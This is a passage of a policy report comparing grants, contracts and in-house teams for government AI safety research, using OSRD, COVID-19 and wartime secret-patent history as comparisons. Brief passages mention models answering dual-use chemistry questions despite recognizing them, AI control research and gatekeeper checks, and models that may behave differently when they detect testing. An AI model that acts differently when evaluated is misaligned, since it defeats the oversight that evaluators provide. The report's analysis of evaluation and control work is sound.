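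The European Union's AI Office has bought evaluation help more directly. In 2025 it opened a tender worth about €9 million, split into six lots. Five covered particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. The office needs this help to enforce the EU's AI Act, so a contract is the natural choice. Separate lots let it hire a biosecurity group for one danger and a cybersecurity firm for another.

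### A benchmark without a purchase

In February 2025, CAISI also announced a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, facilities and expertise but cannot pay its partner. The company gets to work with government experts in return for helping the government build a test that it could not easily have built alone.

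The first result, in October 2026, was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. It focuses on "dual-use" knowledge, which can serve good or bad purposes, such as a method that might produce either a medicine or a poison. Earlier benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognize. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject, experts selected the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

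Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

These results are useful for comparing models, but they do not show how much a model would help a real attacker. A correct written answer may be of little use to someone who lacks the equipment or skill to follow it. An uplift study would be better evidence.

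Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests for any subject the government cared about. The arrangement is a bargain for a center with little money, but a CRADA pays the company nothing, so Scale must expect some other benefit, such as later sales or a better reputation. CAISI may find it harder to get unpaid tests for dangers that no company has a business reason to study.

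### AI Forge

The most ambitious American program is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed with CAISSI and announced in June 2026. Its rationale is that the armed forces and intelligence agencies need AI they can rely on in life-or-death situations, and that the market will not supply it. DARPA (2026) argues that the research problems involved are "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

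This is the usual economic argument for public research, and it is stronger for some of the program's problems than for others. A company that sells AI agents already has good reason to keep them from ignoring instructions, but much less reason to find out how they behave on a battlefield network that an enemy has broken into.

To choose the problems, the organizers brought together frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 challenges in three areas, NSF reports. Interpretability research aims to make a model's behavior and decisions understandable to people, control research seeks strong evidence that a model will stay within set limits, and robustness research aims to keep a model working properly under attack.

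Universities do the research. DARPA told them to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. In the first round the cap was $1.5 million, including overhead. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that operates the program's website, sets out the process:

1. A university joins the AI Forge forum and sends in a five-page abstract on one of the challenges.
2. A governing council picks the abstracts that will go forward, and those teams present their ideas at a "Pitch Day."
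3. The council chooses the winners.
4. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the forum, negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

Under AI Forge, a university legally receives a subcontract, but the arrangement has much in common with a grant. Officials and companies set the problem, and the university proposes its own solution and competes with others for the money. AI Forge has more open competition and a stricter time limit than OSRD's loose contracts did.

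AI Forge has unusual rules on inventions. It expects teams to release their work under a permissive open-source license, which would let anyone use it for free, instead of relying on the patent rights that the Bayh-Dole Act gives universities. Frontier companies are more likely to try a safety method if they don't have to negotiate for the right to use it.

Other rules narrow the pool of applicants. Each university can submit only one abstract per round, so a university with several strong teams has to choose among them before any outside reviewer sees their ideas. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, although other foreign researchers can join with approval. National laboratories and FFRDCs cannot take part, so the program cannot fund a joint project between a university and Los Alamos, even on a subject where the laboratory has most of the expertise.

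Universities were keen to join. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. By late August 2026 the forum had 129 institutions, and applications for the first round had closed, as GovSignals' *AI Forge* confirms. But the website listed no active projects or published results.

The organizers have since revised the agenda for a second round. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas, including a new area called AI assurance. One challenge is to verify scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts, and another is to control AI that does research on its own. These are close to the central questions of alignment theory, so AI Forge may support more basic work than its military purpose suggests.

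In late November, six months after AI Forge's launch, its website still listed no awards and the program had no public research. Riverside Research may have signed subcontracts without announcing them. The website is good evidence of what the government wants to study and how many universities want funding.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which resembles DARPA, has taken a bigger risk on a single idea, which is to get mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Its Safeguarded AI program began in 2024 with a planned budget of £59 million, about twice that of the Alignment Project's first round.

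Researchers write a mathematical model of the setting where the AI will work, such as an electricity grid, and a precise definition of what counts as safe. A "gatekeeper" then checks the AI's proposed actions against both and allows only those with a proof of safety or a strong enough bound on the risk. The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is, so an action proved safe for an idealized grid may be unsafe on a real one with a faulty switch. This problem is easier to handle for a power grid than for a chatbot, whose setting includes the beliefs and moods of millions of people.

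The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) chooses an ambitious goal and pays outside teams to pursue it, so its funding is closer to the loose contracts of the wartime US Office of Scientific Research and Development than to an open grant. ARIA can tolerate some failures. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans to raise ARIA's total budget from £220 million in 2026/27 to £400 million in 2029/30, but AI safety is only one of the subjects that budget covers.

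### Which kinds of work have little public money?

Adding these budgets together would give a misleading total. ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's backers, so the total would count some money twice. Some figures are also annual while others cover several years, and AISI's budget pays for both testing and research.

Even by a generous count, this funding is small compared with the wartime program's. OSRD spent roughly $1.5 billion a year in 2022 prices, while AISI and CAISSI together have about $90 million a year, excluding new British funding. The figures needn't match, because OSRD had to cover everything from radar to malaria, but a government that cites OSRD as its model for AI safety is not yet spending at a similar scale.

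Testing unreleased models has the most secure public funding, at least in Britain. Classified testing depends on what TRAINS members can spare. Applied researchers in the United States are waiting for AI Forge, and their long experiments on capable models are expensive, so a delay does real harm. Theory also gets little funding, but theorists mostly need salaries, and a few million pounds can support a lot of them. A gap between funding rounds is a greater risk for theory, because people who have just entered the field may leave.

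| Kind of work | Main public programs | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models | AISI, CAISSI | Substantial in Britain (a large part of £60 million a year), small in the United States (part of $10 million a year) |
| Testing that needs classified knowledge | TRAINS | Hard to trace, because members use their own resources |
| Shared test tools and standards | AISI's Inspect, NIST, CAISSI with Scale, DARPA contracts, the EU tender | Small, in separate pieces of about $2 million to $10 million |
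| Applied research on training and monitoring | AISI's own staff, the Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund, AI Forge | Moderate in Britain; little in the United States until AI Forge makes awards |
| Theory | The Alignment Project, Safeguarded AI, some NSF grants | Small and irregular, apart from Safeguarded AI's bet on one approach |

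## Which arrangement gets work started and redirected fastest?

An in-house team usually starts first on a new question because its researchers are already on the payroll. A contractor can be nearly as fast if the agency already has an agreement with it or lets it begin before they sign the final terms, as OSRD did with its letters of intent. Open grants are usually the slowest. This order can change when the agency wants to redirect researchers or build a new team or site.

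### What happened in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent test, because the US government used all three arrangements on one urgent problem in the same year.

When COVID-19 emerged, NIH's own scientists moved first. Chinese researchers released the virus's genetic sequence around January 10, 2020. NIH's Vaccine Research Center, an in-house laboratory, had already worked with the company Moderna on vaccines against related viruses, and by January 13 the two had settled on a design. The first volunteer received a dose nine weeks later, on March 16. The earlier work probably mattered as much as the legal arrangement, because an in-house laboratory that had never studied coronaviruses would have moved much more slowly.

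NIH's grants took longer. *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (Logesvar Balaguru and colleagues, 2022) found an average of 151 days between a call for proposals and an award. That was quick for NIH, where an ordinary application usually waits more than six months after the deadline alone. The 151 days exclude the time NIH spent deciding to issue each call, so the full delay was longer. In 2020 the agency made 1,108 COVID-19 grants worth about $2.2 billion, or 4.9% of its budget, but only two studied how well face masks work.

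A private program showed that much of that wait was avoidable. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched Fast Grants in April 2020. The application took less than half an hour, about 20 reviewers read the proposals, and the program promised a decision within 48 hours. It gave more than $50 million to over 260 projects. The founders report in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021) that 64% of recipients who answered their survey said the work would not have happened without the grant.

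Recipients have an incentive to tell a funder that, and nobody followed the rejected applicants for comparison. Most recipients also already had laboratories and staff, so a sum too small to build a laboratory could redirect them within days. Still, the extra months of a normal review are hard to defend as essential when so many established scientists were waiting for modest amounts of money.

Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program announced on May 15, 2020, relied on contracts and other transaction agreements. In July, officials agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorized the vaccine, which Pfizer developed with its own money. The government had committed up to $483 million to Moderna for development in April, before the program was announced, and it ordered $1.5 billion worth of doses in August. It also committed up to $2.1 billion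 to Sanofi and GSK, whose vaccine fell behind after producing a weak immune response in older adults. Regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later, about seven months after the program began.

Those contracts paid companies to prepare for mass production while the trials were still running. That would normally be reckless, but it made sense because a delay would mean more deaths and everyone agreed on what a successful vaccine had to do. An agency could write a similar contract for software that runs an agreed set of tests on AI models, but not yet for a model that never deceives its users, because there is no agreed test for that.

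NIH moved faster when it bought products. It launched a program for new COVID-19 tests on April 29 and announced $248.7 million in contracts with seven companies on July 31, 93 days later. Some of those companies had nearly finished products, so the comparison with 151 days overstates the speed advantage of contracts. But it still suggests that the grant procedure caused more of the delay than the agency did.

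Moving quickly on one problem can also mean neglecting others. Gross and Sampat argue that the American response concentrated on vaccines when dozens of problems needed research, and that a single body with a broader portfolio might have done better. The fact that only two grants went to masks is consistent with their argument.

### Changing course

DARPA is the usual model for redirecting research quickly. It gives much of the control over a program to one manager, who joins the agency for about three to five years, often from a university or a company. The manager proposes the program, persuades the agency's leaders to pay for it, and writes the call for proposals. Outside experts may advise on the proposals, but the manager has a large say in which teams get the money, and can pick several that are trying rival methods. If a team misses a milestone set in its contract, the manager can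 change its task, cut its budget or end the project, and can move the money to a team that is doing better.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney think the essential features of this arrangement are an agency with flexible rules and program managers with real authority to design programs, choose projects and manage them. They would use it when the research serves a definite mission, the technology is at an early stage where progress is slow but could soon speed up, and existing companies and funders are failing to develop it. Their account of where the model fits is based on reasoning, and no one has run the same program with and without a program manager to see which did better.

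Much applied alignment work meets the first two conditions. The third is less certain, because frontier companies already fund some safety research and may do it faster than any agency could. A program manager would add most on problems those companies neglect. Theory without a clear milestone is a poor fit, because a manager with three years left in the job has little reason to back an idea that needs ten years of work.

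AI Forge uses only part of this arrangement. It has a DARPA program manager, Matthew Marge, but a governing council picks the winners. DARPA planned from the start to update the list of challenges every six months, but each winning team has 12 months to work on the problem it proposed. The program can therefore change what it funds next much sooner than it can redirect current teams.

An agency can redirect its own staff or drop a short contract more easily than it can redirect a grant. But researchers often notice a dead end before officials do, and a grant holder can generally try another method without renegotiating the grant. For a theorist, that may be faster than waiting for instructions from a program manager.

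### Building something new

New public research teams take months to start work or publish results, even when governments hurry. The Radiation Laboratory, hosted by MIT, started more than four months after Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee. In June 2023, the British government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. The team showed some early work at an international summit, then published its first results from tests of language models in May 2024, about 11 months after Hogarth's appointment.

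A new body has fewer precedents and rules to constrain it than an old one, and Gross and Sampat suggest that this may have helped OSRD adapt. They also found no standby agency in the United States that could coordinate research in the same way during a new crisis. AISI and CAISI partly fill that gap for AI evaluation. Keeping a small team between emergencies costs money, but it saves most of a year when the next emergency arrives.

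### What today's calendars look like

Current alignment programs have published enough dates for a rough comparison. The NSF row uses the agency's general planning times of about 90 days to prepare a proposal, six months to review it and another month to process the award. The in-house example is a CAISI test of DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model that anyone could download.

| Program | Announcement | Deadline | Award | First result |
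|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | July 30, 2025 | September 10, 2025 | Planned for November 5–19, 2025; announced February 20, 2026 | Around early 2027, for a one-year project |
| AI Forge, first round | June 1, 2026 | Passed by late August 2026 | None listed by November 25, 2026 | Final demonstration 12 months after the award |
| Standard NSF call | Day 0 | About 3 months later | About 10 months after the call | Often a year or more after the award |
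| In-house test of DeepSeek V3.1 | August 21, 2025 (model's release) | None | None | September 30, 2025 |

The Alignment Project planned to make awards quickly. According to its *How to apply*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would screen short first applications within one week. Shortlisted teams would then have four weeks to write a full proposal with an AISI researcher, and decisions were due three to five weeks after that. Winners would sign a standard, non-negotiable agreement within a week of receiving it.

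The awards came about three months late. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and invited 101 full proposals. New partners had also joined, adding £12 million. The number of applications or the new partners could explain some of the delay, particularly since each funder could score proposals by its own criteria. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the first awards to February 20, 2026, but some winners may have heard earlier. The round took 205 days from launch to that date, nearly eight weeks longer than the average COVID-19 grant took at NIH.

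Contracts can be slow too, as DARPA's AI Forge program illustrates. DARPA saw early that signing the winners' subcontracts might cause delays. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), it asked universities whether they had ever signed such an agreement within 30 days of selection and, if not, which terms had caused the trouble, such as patent rights or limits on publication. Applicants also need a signed endorsement from their university. In late November, the program's website still carried a notice that the next schedule would appear on October 23.

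Other funders promise much quicker answers. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer a 300-word first application within two weeks in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and Thinking Machines, an AI company, promised in *Safety Research Grants* to review proposals within a week of the deadline. UK AISI said in March 2025 that it expected its earlier grant fund to take eight to ten weeks from first application to decision. These are all targets, which can slip a long way, as the Alignment Project's did. NSF also has a faster route for urgent research, called RAPID, which lets its staff award up to $200,000 for a year without sending the proposal to an outside panel.

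### One question by several routes

Suppose OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, had raised a new safety question about whether the model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. The table follows that question through each route in weeks from the release, using the dates above where they exist.

A few rows rely on assumptions. The in-house team takes as long as CAISI took to evaluate DeepSeek V3.1. An outside tester with a standing contract needs two extra weeks to agree on the task. The fast grant starts after a week and runs for six months, the longest term Thinking Machines offers. NSF writes its call on the day of the release, an assumption that favors NSF.

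Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released at least six major models between GPT-5 and the Alignment Project's awards: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. That is about one every five weeks, and the model counts in the rows for longer periods are extrapolated from that rate.

| Route | Work begins | First full result | Major models released before the result |
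|---|---|---|---|
| In-house test | Week 1 | Week 6 | 0 |
| Standing contract | Week 2 | Week 8 | 1 |
| Fast grant | Week 1 | Week 27 | 6 |
| AI Forge | After week 25 | After week 77 | 16 or more |
| Alignment Project | Week 28 | Week 80 | About 17 |
| Standard NSF call | Week 43 | Week 95 | About 20 |

The first two rows are the least certain. CAISSI could use tests it already had, but this question might need a new kind of experiment. Designing one could easily double the time, and a team that needed OpenAI's help to look inside the model would also have to wait for permission. The grant rows slightly overstate the wait for findings, because researchers usually share early results before a project ends. The Alignment Project row depends on luck, because its call happened to be open. If GPT-5 had come out in October, the question would have missed the round.

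A grant that takes 80 weeks is too slow to help anyone decide whether to release or use GPT-5. It might explain why models in general behave differently under test, which would be more useful than a test result for one model. An agency with an urgent question should assign the test to its own staff or a standing contractor, and fund the explanatory research separately.

### Can theory wait?

One objection to comparing arrangements by speed is that long projects, such as theory, lose little by waiting. Another six months of review adds only 10% to a proof that takes five years. A question about what a supervisor can guarantee about a more capable system will not go out of date when a company releases its next model. A funder that decides hastily may also back a weak project that occupies good people for years.

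This is partly right, since a five-year program of mathematics doesn't need a 48-hour decision. But the argument holds only if the result will be just as useful whenever it comes. Suppose a theoretical project takes three years, and developers will settle the design it concerns in four. The result can influence the design for 12 months. A nine-month delay makes the project only 25% longer but cuts that period to three months. It is uncertain whether such deadlines exist, and researchers who expect AI to advance quickly will worry about them more. Gross and Sampat make the same point about extreme crises, in which failing to act soon may leave no long run to plan for.

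If reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, taking longer to decide helps only if someone learns something in the extra time. Four weeks spent improving a proposal with an AISI researcher might well meet that condition, but three months in which the applicant hears nothing does not.

For theorists, the gap between funding rounds is often more damaging than the wait for a decision. When UK AISI announced its first awards in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer, but it later dropped that plan. Keeping to a yearly deadline would help newcomers to the field more than making very fast decisions.

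## How much secrecy does the work need, and what does secrecy cost?

Most alignment research needs no secrecy. A theorem about supervising AI, or an experiment on a model that anyone can download, is more useful when other researchers can read it. Secrecy matters mainly in evaluation, where testers may have to protect four kinds of information.

| What needs protection | Who must not see it | For how long | Who can hold it |
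|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets used in a test, such as how a nuclear weapon works | The public and foreign governments | Often decades | Laboratories and contractors with cleared staff and secure sites |
| Dangerous results, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards | Potential attackers | Until someone fixes the problem, if anyone can | Any researcher who accepts rules on when to publish |
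| A company's unreleased model and trade secrets | Rival companies | Until release for the model, longer for training methods | A government team, or a contractor that sells no competing product |
| Test questions | The developers of the models under test | Until testers stop using them | Anyone who can keep them off the internet |

A university grant rarely suits classified work. Every researcher would need a security clearance, the university would need approved rooms and computers, and officials would have to review papers before publication. An agency could attach those terms to a grant, but few research groups could meet them. Many depend on foreign students, who generally cannot get clearances, and all students need to publish. Some universities also keep classified work off campus, as MIT does by running its own at Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC.

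Grant holders can handle dangerous results and test questions more easily than unreleased models. Computer security researchers often report a flaw to a company privately, give the company about 90 days to fix it, and then publish. A team that builds a test can release its scores and a few sample questions while keeping the rest private. But companies will be reluctant to give an unreleased model to a university group whose members may soon work for a rival.

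### Wartime compartments

For security reasons, OSRD's weapons divisions shared information with each other only as far as the work required. But according to Gross and Sampat, divisions with related problems could have members in common, so one person could spot a useful connection without a report going to everyone. The medical branch was more open, and held meetings of its researchers and circulated non-confidential progress reports.

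The bomb project was much stricter. General Groves wanted each person to know only what the job required, although scientists inside Los Alamos could talk fairly freely. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, most of the people who separated uranium did not know it was for a bomb.

This rule could make the work more dangerous. Decades later, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that Emilio Segrè, a colleague from Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving uranium dissolved in water without the right precautions. The people in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought they were safely below that amount. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount to start a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the engineers changed the plant's design. Feynman liked a good story, but the problem he described is general, because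 engineers cannot prevent an accident if nobody may tell them how it could happen.

### Confidential compounds in the malaria program

The malaria program's problem was closer to the one AI testers face today, because companies owned much of the information it needed. Drug firms had compounds that might treat malaria but did not want to reveal them to competitors. CMR therefore set up categories of information that let firms submit compounds in confidence if they had a commercial interest in them. A central survey tracked the compounds and sent out reports and bulletins.

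The program's leaders quarreled over how much to share. William Mansfield Clark, who ran it, concentrated on protecting the firms, while Bush and A. N. Richards, the chair of CMR, wanted broader disclosure. Protecting the firms mattered because many had signed no formal contract and could stop sending compounds. But a chemist who could not learn about a rival's failures might spend months making the same useless drug. The final survey included compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions, so the rules evidently did not deter many of them.

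CAISSI also depends on voluntary cooperation, and it could use similar categories. A company might let only the test team see a model's parameters, let CAISSI warn other developers about a weakness, and agree before the test that CAISSI will publish the overall result.

The comparison is weaker when the results are bad. A drug firm lost little if CMR's researchers found that one of its compounds did nothing. An AI company could lose customers if testers found its new model dangerous, so it has a reason to call that finding confidential too. The categories should protect what the company brings to the test, such as its model and training methods, but not the finding about whether the model is dangerous.

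### What happened to secret patents

The best evidence on the drawbacks of secrecy comes from wartime patents. On July 1, 1940, Congress gave the Patent Office power to order secrecy for any patent application whose disclosure might harm public safety or defense. Applicants could not appeal, and from 1941 they risked up to two years in prison for violating an order. Officials issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in every 25 applications filed during the war. The economist Daniel Gross studied what happened to the inventions and their owners in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022).

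Sealing a patent application was much easier than unsealing it. Patent examiners sent sensitive applications to reviewers from four agencies, including the Office of Scientific Research and Development. A recommendation from any one agency was enough to seal an application, but all four had to agree to release it early, and getting their agreement could take two to six months. On November 30, 1945, the government lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders. Fewer than 800 were still in force at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

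Gross compared secret patents that had stayed sealed for different lengths of time. Most secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could stay hidden for five years and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked the important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as they cited typical patents from the same field and year, which would suggest that secrecy helps an invention spread.

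The longer an invention had been secret, the less later inventors built on it. *Fact of the Week* (2019), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, reports from an early draft of Gross's study that secret patents filed in 1945, which were secret for less time, received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. Inventions from those two years may have differed in other ways. Gross found no sign that officials had changed their standards, but the share of reviewed applications they sealed rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945.

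He also tested whether secrecy drove patent owners out of the fields where it affected them. He took owners that had patents from before 1940 and at least one wartime secrecy order, and estimated this equation:

$$Y_{it} = \sum_t \beta_t \, \text{SecrecyRate}_{i} \cdot \text{Period}_t + \alpha_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*i* is one owner in one field of technology, and *t* is a five-year period before or after the war. *Y* is 1 if the owner filed at least one patent in the field in that period and 0 otherwise. SecrecyRate is the share of the owner's wartime applications in the field that officials sealed. The terms α, δ and ε again cover lasting differences, changes over time and the unexplained remainder. A negative β after the war means owners with a larger share of sealed applications were more likely to leave the field.

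Gross found that they were, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from owners with fewer than 20 earlier patents and from those without OSRD contracts, who had no government customer for a secret invention. Some may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks many did cut their research, because large firms could have switched to trade secrets more easily than small ones, yet they were less affected.

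To study commercial use, Gross searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalog. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The catalogs cover only one company, and another firm may have sold a similar product in the meantime.

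The policy also seems to have kept inventions secret, since new terms from secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war. A government can therefore probably hide a technology for a few years, and small firms and later inventors will bear much of the harm. Secrecy may harm firms less in alignment research, which relies less on patents, but it could harm later work more, because a safety method that stays secret for five years may be obsolete when it comes out.

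Congress later improved the system with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the act, a secrecy order lasts one year unless an agency renews it, and the applicant can appeal. The Patent Office issued 1,171 orders between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications.

### Classified testing of AI models

The case for classified AI testing is clearest for nuclear weapons, because testers need secret knowledge and publishing a model's correct answers would help someone build a weapon. The national laboratories in the TRAINS taskforce can run these tests, but a university could not.

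In 2024, experts from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment. Anthropic needed to use what they learned without receiving the secrets, so the experts drew up a list of warning signs that they could share with its engineers. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, software that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025, the company reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

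This was a sensible way to divide the work, and it solved the problem Feynman described at Oak Ridge. But outsiders have to take the 96% figure largely on trust. They also cannot tell how well the classifier would work against an expert trying to fool it.

The government is now extending classified testing to cyberattacks. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Companies can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, under terms that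 protect their intellectual property. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

Classification is harder to justify for cyberattacks than for nuclear weapons. Some tests may use unpatched software flaws or the NSA's own methods, but much of the relevant knowledge is public. Britain's AISI has published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, from tests of specific skills and simulated attacks on whole networks.

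There are also doubts about the agencies doing the testing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, points out that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. An agency so depleted needs more outside checking than usual, but classification makes that difficult.

Even the rules for the tests are largely secret. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but kept many details confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). It still hadn't published the framework on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus wrote that these revealed the framework only "very partly" (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been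 partly revealed*). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government can publish the rules while keeping the test questions secret, just as a driving examiner can publish what a driver has to be able to do without revealing the route.

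### CAISSI stops publishing

On June 9, in the same month as the executive order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISSI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. CAISSI could still test models and work with other agencies. The *Journal* linked the decision to fears that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

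The center continued to publish some work after the pause began. On July 8 it released its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated that Chinese model about level with GPT-5.2, an American model from six months earlier. Later that month it and its British counterpart released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. By November, however, the Associated Press was reporting, in the story carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research.

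Fear of misuse does not explain the July exceptions well. Criminals can learn from a report which downloadable model is good at cyberattacks, and its developer cannot take back the copies. An American company that keeps its model on its own computers can fix or restrict it before a report comes out. The July reports did have a defensive use, because the Kimi K3 assessment appeared before the model's planned release for download and gave organizations some time to prepare. Reports on American models could give similar warnings.

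Members of both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His letter is reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's earlier reports had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role and wanted the agency and CAISI to work together.

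On August 13 Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain by September 1 why officials had blocked the reports. He also complained that CAISSI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under Trump's AI plan it was supposed to study both and publish where appropriate. Such findings contain no weapons knowledge, so fear of misuse is a poor reason to withhold them. In November the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

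### Misuse against scrutiny

Supporters of secrecy are right that some findings are dangerous. If testers get a model to produce a workable plan for a biological weapon, the full record of the test contains that plan. Delaying publication does not always help, because nobody can fix every downloaded copy of a model. In such cases, the harm done by one malicious reader could outweigh the benefit from all the others.

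Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking findings, and evaluation is new enough that testers will make mistakes. An outside researcher who reads the methods might notice that the testers gave a model too little time, or that it had recognized the test. Secrecy also limits who can act on a result. A company can fix its own model after a private warning, but its rivals will not know to look for the same weakness, and customers will not know to be careful.

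Even officials may make little use of private findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos a few days before the government forced it offline, but that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Publishing the results would have let other people ask whether the evidence supported the decision, though it would not have given CAISI more power.

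Companies sometimes publish what government testers find. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI discovered and none from CAISSI. AISI's larger staff may explain that difference just as well as secrecy does. These documents are useful, but the company decides what goes into them. Outside partners can publish too. In October, Scale AI released the DualChem results from its work with CAISSI, so even work on a sensitive subject could reach the public through a company despite the halt.

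CAISSI could usually publish part of a finding safely. It could say which model it tested, for which danger, by what general method, how the model scored, and whether the company had fixed the problem. It could hold back the test questions, the exact method of attack and any weapons details. Under a rule modeled on the Invention Secrecy Act, secrecy for the withheld part would end after a fixed period unless an official renewed it and gave a reason. A period of 90 days might suit a software flaw that a company can fix, while nuclear information would need much longer.

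A second team with clearances could check whatever has to stay secret. The Energy Department's two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, already review each other's weapons work. One could repeat the other's tests of an AI model and tell Congress whether the results matched.

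## Which arrangement can attract and equip the researchers?

OSRD put most of the country's leading physicists to work without hiring them. By October 1941, about 16 months after the program began, its research had involved 78% of America's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Gross and Sampat take these figures from Irvin Stewart, who used a directory of the profession, *American Men of Science*, to decide who counted as "top". The figures may include occasional advisers as well as full-time researchers, but no government AI program today involves nearly as large a share of its field.

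### What contracts did and what the war did

OSRD could reach so many people because it paid their employers and covered overhead. A chemist could join a war project and keep the same job, laboratory and colleagues. NDRC also preferred contractors that needed few new staff, so a project often went to a team that already worked together. The Radiation Laboratory was an exception because it drew physicists to MIT from other universities, but they did not have to become civil servants either.

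The war gave scientists reasons to work on OSRD projects. The United States drafted more than 10 million men, so nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. James Conant, a senior OSRD official, later wrote that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle." OSRD also had an office that handled draft deferments for its contractors' employees. A young physicist on a war contract therefore had help staying out of the army, an incentive no alignment funder can offer.

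Stewart's count helps to separate the influence of contracts from that of the war because it dates from October 1941, before the United States entered the war. Contracts had therefore reached most of the leading physicists before Pearl Harbor. But the draft had begun a year earlier, and many scientists already expected to fight Germany. Contracts probably explain how so many people could start so quickly, and the war explains why so few refused. A government today can copy only the contracts, and it has to compete with companies for the same people.

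If researchers all stay in their current jobs, the government gains few experts of its own. The Bell Report, a federal review of research contracting, warned of this danger in 1962.

### What the jobs pay

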